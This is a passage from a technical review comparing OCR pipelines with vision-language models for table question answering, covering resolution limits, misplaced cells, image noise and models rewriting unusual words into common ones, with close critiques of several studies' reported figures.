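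The models made different kinds of errors with images than with OCR text. Given images, one model read the material number KL-840I as KL-8401, and another error replaced a Latin X with the Greek letter chi, which looks the same. Given OCR text, models tended to attach numbers to the wrong row. In one case, the model returned a quantity of 12 from a neighbouring row instead of the correct 3. In another, it returned item 8 with quantity 7 when the line was item 1 with quantity 13.

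Those row errors may be due more to the transcript's format than to OCR itself. SAP's engine kept the layout only by inserting spaces between pieces of text, without marking rows and cells as HTML would. A pipeline with a separate step for table structure might have avoided some of the errors, but the study didn't include one.

Shen and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which raised its score on images from 76.8 to 78.9. They point out that this is higher than the scores for OCR text, but the OCR runs used the old instructions, so the comparison isn't fair.

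### Three routes through the same documents

*DISCO* (Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues, 2026) covers OCR, two-pass reading and direct answering, and scores the transcripts separately. It uses samples of up to 500 items from existing datasets. The questions are about documents in general, not tables specifically. DocVQA has scanned forms and letters, InfographicVQA has posters that mix text and graphics, and DUDE has multi-page documents.

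The scores below are each route's best with GPT-5 mini answering. "Contained" means the right answer appeared somewhere in the response, and "exact" means the response was only the right answer.

| | OCR transcript | Two passes | Direct from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA, contained | 87.6% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| DocVQA, exact | 74.4% | 77.9% | 48.2% |
| InfographicVQA, contained | 75.4% | 71.1% | 78.5% |
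| InfographicVQA, exact | 51.5% | 47.7% | 10.2% |
| DUDE, contained | 56.2% | 55.5% | 49.8% |

When responses are scored on whether they contain the right answer, direct answering does best on the single pages but falls behind on the longer documents. When they must match the answer exactly, it comes last on both kinds of single page. The models gave wordier answers when they worked from the image, which lowers their exact-match scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the extreme case, with direct responses on DocVQA that contained the right answer 90.4% of the time but matched it exactly only 4.7% of the time.

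Benkirane and colleagues attribute the wordiness to prompting, and they are probably right. But the "contained" measure has the opposite fault, since a longer response has more chances to include the right string. On DUDE, for example, the OCR route reached 56.2% with a prompt that produced almost no exact matches. Averaged over prompts, its lead over direct answering shrinks to 2.1 points (51.4% against 49.3%), and direct answering is ahead on exact matches (21.9% against 18.6%). So the evidence that OCR is better for long documents is weak. Direct answering's 3.2-point lead on DocVQA isn't large either, at 16 questions out of 500.

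When Benkirane and colleagues tested transcription alone, the prompt again made a large difference. On handwriting, the OCR systems had a character error rate of 8.7%. The VLMs averaged 17.1% with a general prompt, and the best result with a prompt written for handwriting was 8.0%. The same kind of prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate from 16.3% to 20.1%. On French medical prescriptions, OCR and VLMs had similar error rates, about 65%, partly because the scoring counted a VLM's tidy lists of drug names and doses as errors.

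DenTab similarly compares direct answering with two-pass reading on real tables. Qwen3-VL-32B got 68.5% of sums right directly from the image, and 82.9% when it transcribed the table and wrote a short program to do the sum. The system kept the direct answer if the program failed, so this isn't pure two-pass reading, and the gain comes partly from having software do the arithmetic. Even with an imperfect transcript, this method scored higher than the 76.8% the model got by doing the sums itself from a perfect one. The extra steps raised the running time by 86%.

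### Blurred images

*Beyond OCR Accuracy* (Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that heavy blur favours pipelines over VLMs, even though VLMs can use context to fill in what they can't make out. The test used 7,000 questions about the text in 4,013 blurred images. These showed shop fronts, street signs, packaging and printed pages, not tables in particular.

Two pipelines read the text and passed it to Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM. In the end-to-end version, the same VLM answered from the blurred image. The pipelines' text recognition had gone through additional training on blurred text, but the VLM had not:

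| System | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| TrOCR with a custom text detector | 28.0% | 57.5% |
| PaddleOCR | 32.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, directly from the image | 38.0% | not tested |

Before that training, the VLM beat both pipelines. The experiment therefore shows that training on blurred text greatly improves results on blurred text, but not that pipelines handle blur better than the VLM, which didn't get the same training.

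The pipeline's 57.5% exact-match rate is also hard to reconcile with its average of 0.54 on a second score that Vatsi and colleagues report. That score gives full credit for exact matches and partial credit for near misses, so its average over the same answers can't be lower than the exact-match rate. The two figures must come from different sets of answers, or from different ways of cleaning them up, which makes the 19.5-point lead over the VLM somewhat less certain.

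Hamdi and colleagues measured how blur affects a VLM's transcripts of tables, but not its answers about them. Strong blur lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score for table structure from 89.5 to 81.5, and shrinking the image to a quarter of its size lowered it to 78.6. Heavy JPEG compression made little difference. They didn't run a conventional OCR pipeline on the same blurred tables, so we still don't know which design blur affects more on tables.

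### Comparing transcripts instead of answers

People may also cite *Benchmarking Table Extraction* (Nunes, Rolla and colleagues, 2025) in this debate, but it makes none of the three comparisons. The study had several VLMs and a conventional system, Table Transformer with PaddleOCR, transcribe 1,000 table images from scientific papers, and scored only the transcripts. All the tables were simple, with no merged cells.

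| | GPT-4o | Table Transformer with OCR |
|---|---|---|
| GriTS (structure and text) | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Structure only | 94.9% | 98.2% |
| Missing rows | 0.3% | about 3% |
| Extra rows | 5.2% | 0.7% |

The paper's abstract says that VLMs are "far better" at the text in the cells, which overstates these results. GPT-4o was slightly ahead of the conventional system overall, but the other three VLMs were well behind it, with GriTS scores of 65.2% to 76.3%. Table Transformer's advantage on structure may not extend to other documents, because the researchers who created it also created the collection that these tables came from.

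The row errors matter more for question answering than the 1.8-point difference in GriTS. GPT-4o rarely lost a row but often added one, while the conventional system did the reverse. Either error can make a count or total wrong. For a lookup, a missing row is worse, because an extra row usually leaves the correct one in place.

Thomas and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, VLMs with no special training, were strong at recognising the structure of tables in business documents. Results like these bear on which transcriber to use in two-pass reading, but not directly on whether to use a transcript at all.

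### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from studies that change the answering model along with the input, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of OCR. *CoReTab* (2026) finds language models with OCR text far behind VLMs and takes this as evidence that VLMs are necessary for table images. Its language models are Llama 2 and TableLlama, which both follow unfamiliar instructions poorly even when the text is correct. *Tables Decoded* reaches the opposite conclusion and reports a 9.2-point gain for its pipeline on the company-report questions from TableVQA-Bench. Its answering model was a version of Llama 3 trained on the pipeline's own table format. On Wikipedia tables with correct text, that training raised exact matches from 16.9% to 54.0%.

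VLMs that reason equally well can also differ in how well they read. On the dental estimates, Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.2% and 74.5% with correct HTML, but 44.9% and 61.7% from the images. With a reasonable transcript, a pipeline would probably be the better choice for Ministral, while the choice for Qwen would be close. SAP's results show the same pattern: OCR text raised Claude 3 Opus's score by 20 points but didn't improve the Gemini models' scores. This explains why a paper from 2024 and one from 2026 can make opposite recommendations that are each correct for the models tested.

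Larger tables lead to more errors in both approaches. Small VLMs lose a lot of accuracy on big images, and OCR engines have more cells to get wrong. *Texts or Images?* measures only the effect on VLMs, and the MMTab results mostly show the effect on OCR, since the VLM there worked from downscaled images. Testing a large current VLM and a current parser on the same big tables, with the same answering model, would be more informative than either set of results.

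DISCO's advice to prefer OCR for long documents is not a reason to prefer it for a single table, even a large one. On DUDE, a system has to find the relevant passage among several pages, and text is a compact way to handle many pages. Neither reason applies to a question about one cropped table.

How far a pipeline falls behind direct answering can depend heavily on its OCR service. On the infographics in DISCO, GPT-5 mini's responses contained the right answer 78.5% of the time when it worked directly from the image, 75.4% with text from Microsoft's Azure OCR service, and 36.8% with text from Mistral's.

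A VLM can also answer questions about a page well even when it transcribes the page poorly. GPT-5 nano's transcripts of the DocVQA pages contained only 44.8% of the answers, and two-pass reading with that model scored 42.5%. The model scored 87.7% when it was given the image and the question together. It could evidently read most of the answers but failed to transcribe many of them when it had to copy the whole page without knowing the question.

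## Why vision-language models misread or misplace cells

A VLM can misread a cell or take its answer from the wrong one. Asked for Repair's profit in 2024, which is 14, it might answer 74 because it mistook the 1 for a 7, or 103 because it read the Storage row above. Neither answer looks suspicious. Misreading depends largely on how much of the image's detail reaches the model, but a model can pick the wrong cell even when the image is sharp.

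### Resolution and visual tokens

Table-LLaVA had to shrink MMTab's HiTab images from an average width of 3,194 pixels to 336. A character that was ten pixels wide in such an image keeps

10 × 336 / 3,194 = 1.05 pixels

Simple dot displays draw a digit about five dots wide and seven high. If a digit in an image is only one pixel wide, a model can't tell a 3 from an 8, and better training can't help because the image no longer contains the difference.

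The encoder then cuts the small picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. If the picture keeps its proportions, each patch covers about 133 by 133 pixels of the original. With rows 30 pixels apart, the encoder has to fit about four rows, with 13 characters from each, into one visual token.

Newer VLMs avoid such extreme shrinking. InternVL2 cuts a large image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, encodes each tile, and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. This keeps the print legible, but a tile boundary can separate a number from its header. Qwen2.5-VL accepts images of many sizes and makes one visual token for each 28-by-28-pixel patch. A HiTab image of 3,194 by 870 pixels then takes about 3,500 tokens, and doubling its width and height would quadruple that.

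Long inputs take more time and memory, so developers often limit their length. *CoReTab* limited Qwen2.5-VL to 1,024 visual tokens per image. The HiTab image has to shrink to 54% of its width to fit, which reduces a ten-pixel character to 5.4 pixels. That is just enough for a digit, but a decimal point or a minus sign could easily disappear.

The table images in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Recognition and Understanding over Chemical Tables* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) average 3,687 by 4,086 pixels. An image of that size would take about 19,000 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL. Shrinking it to fit a limit of 1,024 tokens would reduce every character to less than a quarter of its original width.

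Tables usually take far fewer tokens as text than as images. *Texts or Images?* limits small tables to 288 text tokens and 2 million pixels, which is about 2,550 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL.

An experiment with GPT-4V, which *CoReTab* reprints from Zheng and colleagues, gives an idea of what extra pixels are worth. The model answered 100 to 200 questions from each dataset, with images at two resolutions:

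| | 512 pixels | 2,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| AIT-QA (airline company tables) | 19.0% | 62.5% |
| WTQ | 22.5% | 48.0% |
| HiTab | 9.5% | 27.5% |
| TABMWP | 60.0% | 60.5% |

Higher resolution made almost no difference on TABMWP, whose tables average only 14 cells, but it at least doubled the score on each of the other datasets. GPT-4V still got most of the HiTab questions wrong at the higher resolution, so small text explains only some of its errors.

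### Reading a cell and finding it

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues gave seven VLMs from 2024 and 2025 three tasks on the same chemistry tables. The models had to transcribe the whole table, return the content of the cell at a given row and column, and give the row and column of a given value. Four of the models scored as follows:

| | Whole table (TEDS) | Content at a given position | Position of a given value |
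|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4 | 33.9% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 29.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.5 | 31.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.5 | 17.0% | 35.2% |

A model that can transcribe most of a table accurately must be able to read most of its cells. Yet these models returned the wrong content 66% to 83% of the time when they had to look it up by numbered position.

Part of the difficulty is that the model has to count to find "row 14, column 5", whereas people normally ask for a cell by its labels. The VLMs in the same study scored between 80% and 88% on ordinary questions that required several successive lookups, so the low scores for numbered positions overstate how often a VLM picks the wrong cell in normal use.

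Training can greatly improve the counting. On MMTab's version of the task, Qwen2.5-VL 7B returned the right content for 31.1% of numbered positions. After training on the *CoReTab* examples, which combine written reasoning with Python code, it reached 85.3%. Removing the code from the training examples lowered the average over all the table structure tasks from 87.8 to 69.8.

A training experiment by Jiang and colleagues separates reading from locating more directly. They trained the visual encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B either to copy tables or to match cells with their positions, then tested both abilities:

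| Encoder training | Copying into HTML (TEDS) | Copying into Markdown (TEDS) | Giving a cell's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 88.2 | 38.6% |
| Copying only | 69.7 | 91.3 | 44.8% |
| Locating only | 58.1 | 88.5 | 57.6% |

Training a model to locate cells raised its position score by 19 points but left its copying about the same. Training it to copy cells improved both abilities, though locating improved less. The two abilities therefore overlap only partly.

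### How row and column slips arise

To find Repair's profit for 2024, a VLM has to match the number with its row label and year using the positions of its visual tokens. In a wide table, the row label and the number may be 2,000 pixels apart. If the rows are 30 pixels apart and each token covers 28 pixels, a vertical error of one token is enough to make the model read the next row.

A model can read from the wrong column when a table has two levels of headers. In the table with revenue and operating profit side by side, a model that matches "Repair" and "2024" but not the upper header may return the revenue of 210 instead of the profit of 14.

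The label in a merged cell appears only once, often in the middle of the rows it covers. If "Europe" covers four countries, the word may be beside the second or third, leaving blank space beside the first and fourth. A model that reads straight across from the fourth country finds no region, and the nearest label may be "Asia", just below.

These tables are also hard to read from text input, and the image can help. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, text input led to values from the wrong group of columns, while the image led to the right ones.

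*TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on different kinds of tables, using 3,000 questions based on existing datasets and ten images for each question. In the main test, models had to answer without written reasoning. GPT-5.4 got 73.0% right on simple grids, 81.7% on tables with multi-level headers or merged cells, 68.9% on long tables, and 61.3% on questions that involved several tables.

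The paper's abstract describes a pronounced drop in performance on complex layouts. The results for long tables and multi-table questions fit that description, but 23 of the 29 models did better on tables with complicated headers than on simple grids. However, the questions differed between groups, and those about simple grids may have been harder, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the headers.

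Yang and colleagues changed the table images while keeping the questions the same. GPT-5.4 scored 73.6% on the original images and 84.8% when cells that the question didn't need were hidden. The remaining characters were no easier to read, but there were fewer wrong cells to choose from. Hiding cells also reveals which figures matter, so part of the gain probably came from easier reasoning. Splitting the table into separate blocks lowered the score to 68.8%. Fading the gridlines and warping the table lowered it to 70.4%, so the model seems to depend only slightly on printed lines.

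### What a better visual encoder can fix

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the visual encoder matters by connecting two encoders in turn to the same language decoder and asking questions from FinQA, a dataset about financial reports. One encoder came from Qwen2-VL. The other came from the document parser MinerU2.5, whose developers had further trained the Qwen2-VL encoder on documents and tables.

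| Encoder | From the image | With the correct facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 57.8% | 79.8% |
| MinerU2.5 | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The choice of encoder hardly mattered when the correct facts were supplied, so the 14.4-point difference must come from extracting the facts from the image. The better encoder closed about two thirds of the gap between working from the image and being given the facts.

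Jiang and colleagues conclude that visual perception is the main bottleneck. But a model given the facts doesn't have to find the right cells or read them, so the test can't show which of these two steps the better encoder improved. About a fifth of the answers were wrong even with the correct facts, and no encoder could fix those errors.

They then developed MERIT, which trains Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages. The first stage trains only the visual encoder, on about 184,000 examples of copying tables, locating cells, recognising cell colours and answering questions. The second trains the language decoder on 8,025 worked answers that cite the cells they use by row, column and value. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these answers, and GPT-5.5 checked them.

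The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model tries each question eight times, and a program gives separate rewards for citing the right cells, calculating correctly, reaching the right answer and following the format.

To see what each stage contributed, Jiang and colleagues trained versions with some stages left out. These are average scores from images on five datasets (TABMWP, WTQ, TAT-QA, TabFact and InfoTabs):

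| Training of the language decoder | Original encoder | Adapted encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.05% | 76.07% |
| Worked answers | 84.46% | 83.34% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.40% | 75.98% |
| Both | 84.50% | 85.45% |

Adapting the encoder alone raised accuracy by 0.01 points before rounding, though it had raised the average on six tests of table structure from 46.9 to 53.5. With only one kind of decoder training, the adapted encoder did slightly worse than the original. It helped only in the full sequence, by 0.95 points.

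Most of the total 9.4-point gain came from the worked answers, which teach a model to pick out cells and use them. The encoder may have mattered less here than in the FinQA test because Qwen3-VL is newer than Qwen2-VL and its encoder probably needed less improvement.

Jiang and colleagues also compared text and images as input on the five datasets:

| Model | Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
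| Qwen3-8B, a language model | Clean text | 81.61% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Image | 76.05% |
| Qwen3-8B after the same decoder training | Clean text | 82.62% |
| MERIT | Clean text | 83.42% |
| MERIT | Image | 85.45% |
| MERIT | Image and clean text | 86.70% |

Before any table training, the text-only model scored 5.6 points higher than the VLM of the same size. The gap was widest on WTQ, at 76.2% against 61.0%. The text-only model's input came from the datasets, not OCR, so a real pipeline would have had a smaller lead, or none.

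MERIT did better with images than with text, but its training on images may have put it at a disadvantage with text alone. Even with both inputs, it scored 76.4% on WTQ, about the same as the plain language model before training.

MERIT's improvement carried over poorly to other data. On five datasets outside the training set, the average score rose from 52.3% to 54.9%. The score on one of them, a financial dataset called FinMMR, rose by 15.7 points, while the average of the other four fell slightly. On FinQA, the model's score fell from 48.55% before training to 47.60% after. Some of MERIT's gain on the original five datasets therefore probably came from learning those datasets' conventions.

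### Which mistakes are most common

*CoReTab* analyzes a sample of 100 wrong answers its trained model gave to table questions. Of these, 72 came from errors in extracting cells, mainly because of small text in large tables or difficult layouts. Another 22 came from faulty arithmetic logic, and 3 from errors in turning correct reasoning into code. In a similar sample from fact-checking tasks, 76 errors came from extracting cells incorrectly.

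The test conditions raised the share of extraction errors. Python did the calculations, which removed many arithmetic mistakes, and the limit of 1,024 visual tokens made small print harder to read. The count of extraction errors also combines misread cells with misplaced ones.

Jiang and colleagues counted the two separately, using a language model to classify most of the errors. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B 1,495 questions from the five datasets and 486 about tables with coloured cells. These are its errors before and after MERIT training:

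| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or missed cell content | 57 | 42 |
| Value from the wrong row, column or header | 27 | 18 |
| Colour ignored or misidentified | 83 | 68 |
| Wrong reasoning from correct evidence | 199 | 133 |
| All errors, including misunderstood questions | 405 | 290 |

Misreading was twice as common as misplacing, and faulty reasoning was more common than both combined. One question required subtracting Animal Planet's 183 million international subscribers from Discovery Channel's 246 million. The model found Animal Planet but answered that Discovery Channel wasn't listed, although it was in the first row.

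Yang and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in 100 errors by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. They attributed 32% to spatial alignment, 29% to reasoning or calculation, 22% to misunderstood table structure, and only 4% to text recognition alone.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the errors are labeled. Yang and colleagues give an example of a spatial alignment failure in which GPT-5.4 read 11.8 as 15.8, probably because of a nearby 15.2. The error reversed a comparison between men and women, so the model returned 16.3 instead of 22.9. They acknowledge that the model had the right row. Jiang and colleagues would presumably have counted this as a misreading, so the 4% is probably too low. *TableVista* also has many long tables and multi-table questions, which offer more chances to pick the wrong cell.

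Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the errors in *TableVista*. GPT-5.4's average over all ten kinds of picture rose from 72.1% to 95.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 51.4% to 96.2%. Reasoning can't recover a digit that is too blurred to make out, so illegible print can't have caused most of the original errors. Writing out the steps may help a model find the right cell as well as do the arithmetic, because it can name the row and column before giving a figure.

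For clean, legible tables, giving the model room to reason is likely to help more than raising the resolution. The same may not be true of large tables under a tight token limit.

VLMs may also make poor use of formatting, even though their input includes the shading and bold type that a Markdown transcript drops. On questions about the chemistry tables, the VLMs scored 33 to 53 out of 100 for bold text and 41 to 59 for colour, while people scored about 98 on both. Two of the models each have the same score for bold as for colour, which looks like a copying error in the paper, but such an error would not explain the large gap between the models and people.

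### Scans and photographs

MirageTVQA, a test by Singh, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Translation and Noise*, is the source of an alarming figure about noisy scans. They drew tables as clean images, then made copies with slight rotation, skew, blur, compression, specks, scan lines and shadows. Four open models answered the English questions from both versions, with exact-match scoring:

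| Model | Clean | Noisy | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.79% | 12.87% | 0.92 | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 8B | 17.53% | 16.62% | 0.91 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 23.15% | 20.36% | 2.79 | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 25.52% | 16.50% | 9.02 | 35.3% |

The abstract reports a drop of over 35% "for the best models", but only one model lost that much. The figure is relative, and the model's absolute drop was 9 points. Singh and colleagues call the trend consistent and don't explain why the largest model scored below a smaller model in the same family. The paper gives 17.53% elsewhere as the score of Qwen3-8B, so there may also be a labelling mistake.

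*TableVista* tested the same 72B model with similar noise (specks, lower resolution, tilt and watermarks). The model's score fell from 55.5% to 51.1%, a relative loss of 8%, while GPT-5.4 lost 2.8 points. The 35% figure looks like an outlier, and a loss of a few points is a better guess for moderate noise.

Language may matter more than image noise. On clean images in MirageTVQA, Qwen2.5-VL 72B averaged 13.6% across all languages, about half its English score.

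To simulate photographs, Yang and colleagues put the question and the table into one screenshot, then added perspective distortion and the wavy moiré patterns that appear in photos of screens. Scores fell from 69.4% on the plain screenshot to 67.3% for GPT-5.4, from 57.4% to 54.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and from 29.4% to 20.7% for the smaller Gemma-4-26B.

In one of these pictures, GPT-5.4 extracted all the relevant numbers but missed the word "largest" in the question, so it returned two business sectors instead of one. Typing the question separately avoids this error.

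All of this noise was artificial. Real photographs can also have creases, glare and curved pages, and neither study measured their effect.

### Visual errors in the newest models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting mugs or reading a sign. No task category covers tables, but 58% of the tasks include an image, and some of those require reading text in the image. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

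Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. In 40% of the cases examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A comparable error in a table would return the figure from the next row.

The 73% figure doesn't apply to table questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, which favours known weak spots, and another language model classified the errors. The results do show that the best models still make simple visual mistakes, including about where things are.

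More reasoning did little to prevent these errors. To measure reliability, Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each task and gave credit only if a model got every version right on four tries. By this measure, raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high improved its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. On tasks that involved reading text in images, the average gain over the 18 models was 5.7 points.

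Reasoning probably helps a VLM much more with using what it has read than with reading it. This would explain the apparent conflict with *TableVista*, where reasoning raised scores greatly. Its questions took about four to seven steps on average, so the models had plenty to work out after reading the figures.

Repeating the question has limits too. By the stricter measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest at 92.4%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on every attempt. A second model can also repeat the first one's mistake, because different models tended to fail on the same version of a task. Where at least three models failed, the hardest version accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on versions at random.

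## Plausible rewriting and skipped reasoning in vision-language models

A VLM can get a question about a table wrong even when the print is sharp and it is using the right cell. It may replace an unusual entry with a more common one, an error called rewriting. It may also read every figure correctly but answer without doing the steps the question requires.

### Why a likely word can replace the printed one

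A VLM's language decoder tends to produce common words and phrases because it was trained on ordinary text. Researchers call this tendency a language prior. It usually helps. For example, if a coffee stain covers half of the word "Storage", the decoder can still produce the right label.

The same tendency does harm when the unusual text is correct. Suppose a customer list includes a Mr Jonson, without an h. If the print alone favours "Jonson" over "Johnson" by 20 to 1, but the decoder's training favours "Johnson" by 50 to 1, the combined odds are 50 to 20 for "Johnson", a probability of 71%. These numbers are invented, and a VLM doesn't calculate the two parts separately, but they show how it can replace a legible name with a more common one.

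Numbers should be less at risk, because nothing in ordinary language makes 438 more likely than 433, except when the rest of the table makes a number predictable. If eleven rows of a price list have 9.99 and the twelfth has 9.89, the pattern makes the model more likely to write 9.99 again.

### Amazon's tests with altered words

Lee, Mohta and colleagues at Amazon (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured rewriting by deliberately misspelling words in 891 arXiv papers and 815 GitHub documents. They altered some of the words with four or more letters in three ways: replacing every letter at random ("standard" became "xkpmewqi"), shuffling the letters between the first and the last ("sdanartd"), and swapping in similar-looking letters ("stsnbard"). They then turned the altered text into page images for seven systems to transcribe, and a faithful transcript would keep the misspellings.

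The average arXiv paper had 167 altered words out of 1,361. This is how the alterations changed the word-level F1 score:

| System | F1 on original papers | Random letters | Shuffled letters | Similar-looking letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.64 | −1.91 | −6.48 | −12.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 90.67 | −9.88 | −11.38 | −14.18 |
| MinerU2.5 | 89.74 | −2.20 | −3.15 | −7.64 |
| GLM-OCR | 91.66 | +0.52 | +0.23 | −1.63 |
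| Tesseract | 88.96 | −0.82 | +0.35 | −0.18 |

Tesseract, a conventional OCR engine, scored almost as well on the altered text as on the original, so the altered words were legible. Qwen3-VL-235B had the best score on the original papers, but its score fell to 80.2, well below Tesseract's 88.8, when letters were replaced with similar-looking ones. In 80% of its errors on those words, the model output the original word.

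Some of those restorations may be ordinary misreadings, because confusing two similar letters can undo the alteration by accident. This probably explains why 15% of Tesseract's errors on the same words also restored the original. Shuffled words give clearer evidence, since a single misreading can't put the letters back in order. On these, 69% of Qwen3-VL-235B's errors restored the original, while none of Tesseract's did.

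GLM-OCR, a small VLM trained for transcription, also restored the original word in 66% of its errors on similar-looking letters, but it made far fewer errors. The share of errors that are rewrites therefore doesn't show how often a system rewrites.

A follow-up with the same main title, by Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), tested 15 systems on 1,455 single pages in English, Chinese and Korean. On English pages with shuffled words, the word error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points for InternVL3.5-4B, 3.3 for Qwen3-VL-4B and 1.9 for GPT-5.4 mini, but by only 0.2 for Tesseract and 0.1 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. None of Gemini 3 Flash's errors on these words restored the original, so a VLM doesn't necessarily rewrite what it reads. Using a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a comparison of Qwen3-VL sizes, the error rate rose by 1.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and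 1.9 for the 30-billion-parameter model.

The researchers also highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it, a task closer to reading a single table cell. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of cases where the letters were shuffled and 6.0% of cases where letters were replaced with similar-looking ones. The 20 shuffled words it restored all had four to seven letters. Many table labels and abbreviations are that short, although 20 cases are too few to establish a cutoff.

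In 19 of the 20 cases, the alteration changed the model's internal representation of the word relatively little. The model also gave altered words more weight than normal ones in several of its layers. Lee, Ak and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration but doesn't act on it.

In their analysis, shuffled words also seemed to raise Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unaltered words around them from 0.40% to 2.93%, which would be worrying for tables. But the model's error rate on the shuffled words themselves was only 3.95% in the same analysis, whereas it failed to copy 31% of them exactly when they were highlighted. The two tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that the analysis may have assigned some errors to the wrong words.

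### Names, codes and figures

Both Amazon studies altered words but not numbers, and neither specifically tested tables. The evidence on numbers, the entries that matter most in tables, comes from smaller tests and individual examples.

VLMs sometimes rewrite names. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested OCR systems and VLMs on 175 scanned pages from the archives of Uruguay's dictatorship. The VLM Qwen 3.6 had a median character error rate of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for the best conventional system. Yet VLMs replaced some people's names with other names and one country with another, mostly where the print was clearly legible. In lists of names, which closely resemble a table column, some VLMs added people who weren't on the page. These additions could cause wrong answers about how many people were listed or whether a certain person was among them.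 The paper gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them.

DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* gives a better idea of how often this happens in clean print. The consortium, which works on accessible publishing, ran nine tools on a 317-page Canadian report and compared about 70,000 words of running text, leaving out tables. Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 made four unwanted changes, of which three tidied up spelling or grammar and one turned the surname Mae into Mac. ABBYY FineReader, a conventional OCR program, made one error after the testers added French to its language settings.

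Other tools made worse errors. Mistral OCR changed the place name Portapique to "Portuguese" in all five runs, and Marker changed "denturist" to "dentist" in all seven. Equalify Reflow changed Highway 4 to Highway 2, but only in one run out of five. Running a tool twice and comparing the results could therefore catch the highway error, but not the errors in the place name or occupation.

Four changes in 70,000 words of ordinary prose is a low rate. The rate could be higher for a table full of surnames, abbreviations and part numbers, because it contains many more entries that a model might "correct".

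A model may have no common word to substitute for a code, but it can still misread the characters. When the highlighted word consisted of random letters, Qwen3-VL-4B never restored the original word, but it copied only 76% of these strings exactly, compared with 96% of normal words. Another 17% were off by one or two characters, which in a product code produces a silent error. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-OCR turned "ayreadl" into "already" but misread the random string "EYuoV" as "E'vuol".

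The most direct evidence on figures comes from *LinguDistill* (2026), which describes extra training to strengthen a small VLM's language ability. The researchers examined 172 questions that the model answered correctly before this training and incorrectly afterwards. In its incorrect answers, the model changed PEAEC to "peace", 5.04 to 5 and 25.9 to 25, although 25.9 rounds to 26. The training may have changed the model in other ways, but these errors are what one would expect from a stronger language prior.

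On the financial documents that He and colleagues tested, PP-OCRv5, a conventional engine, got 95.7% of the marked numbers right, 90.3% of the dates and 86.6% of the names of reporting companies. GLM-OCR, which uses a VLM, got 93.2%, 98.5% and 97.8%. A language prior could explain this difference, since it helps with dates and company names but not with arbitrary numbers. But MinerU2.5, which also uses a VLM, did better on numbers than either, so VLMs aren't necessarily worse at reading numbers.

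### Telling a model not to correct, and asking it to

Instructing a model to copy text exactly only partly prevents rewriting. In a test by Lee, Ak and colleagues, telling Qwen3-VL-4B not to fix any words cut the rise in its error rate on shuffled words from 2.0 to 1.1 points, but raised its error rate on normal pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. In the DAISY Consortium's test, a similar instruction reduced Gemini's unwanted changes to between zero and two per run, down from four.

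The prompt in the Uruguayan study told the models not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages, but most of the VLMs still wrote plausible words for an area of a page where nothing was readable. Adjusting the models themselves is no more dependable. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tried several adjustments on VLMs as they read Ancient Greek and Arabic editions, and these changes often helped in one language and hurt in the other.

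A model prone to fixing mistakes may still be poor at finding them. *ReViCo* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,229 photographs of signs, menus, labels and other everyday text, some with genuine spelling mistakes. ByteDance's Seed-2.0 corrected every mistake in 71% of the faulty images, but GPT-4o did so in only 26%. Only 19% of the words that Qwen3-VL-235B reported as wrong were actually wrong. If such a model corrected a table without being asked, many of its changes could damage correct entries.

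*Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) gives one reason that models miss mistakes. A model may read a miswritten character as a familiar one, so it has no mistake to report.

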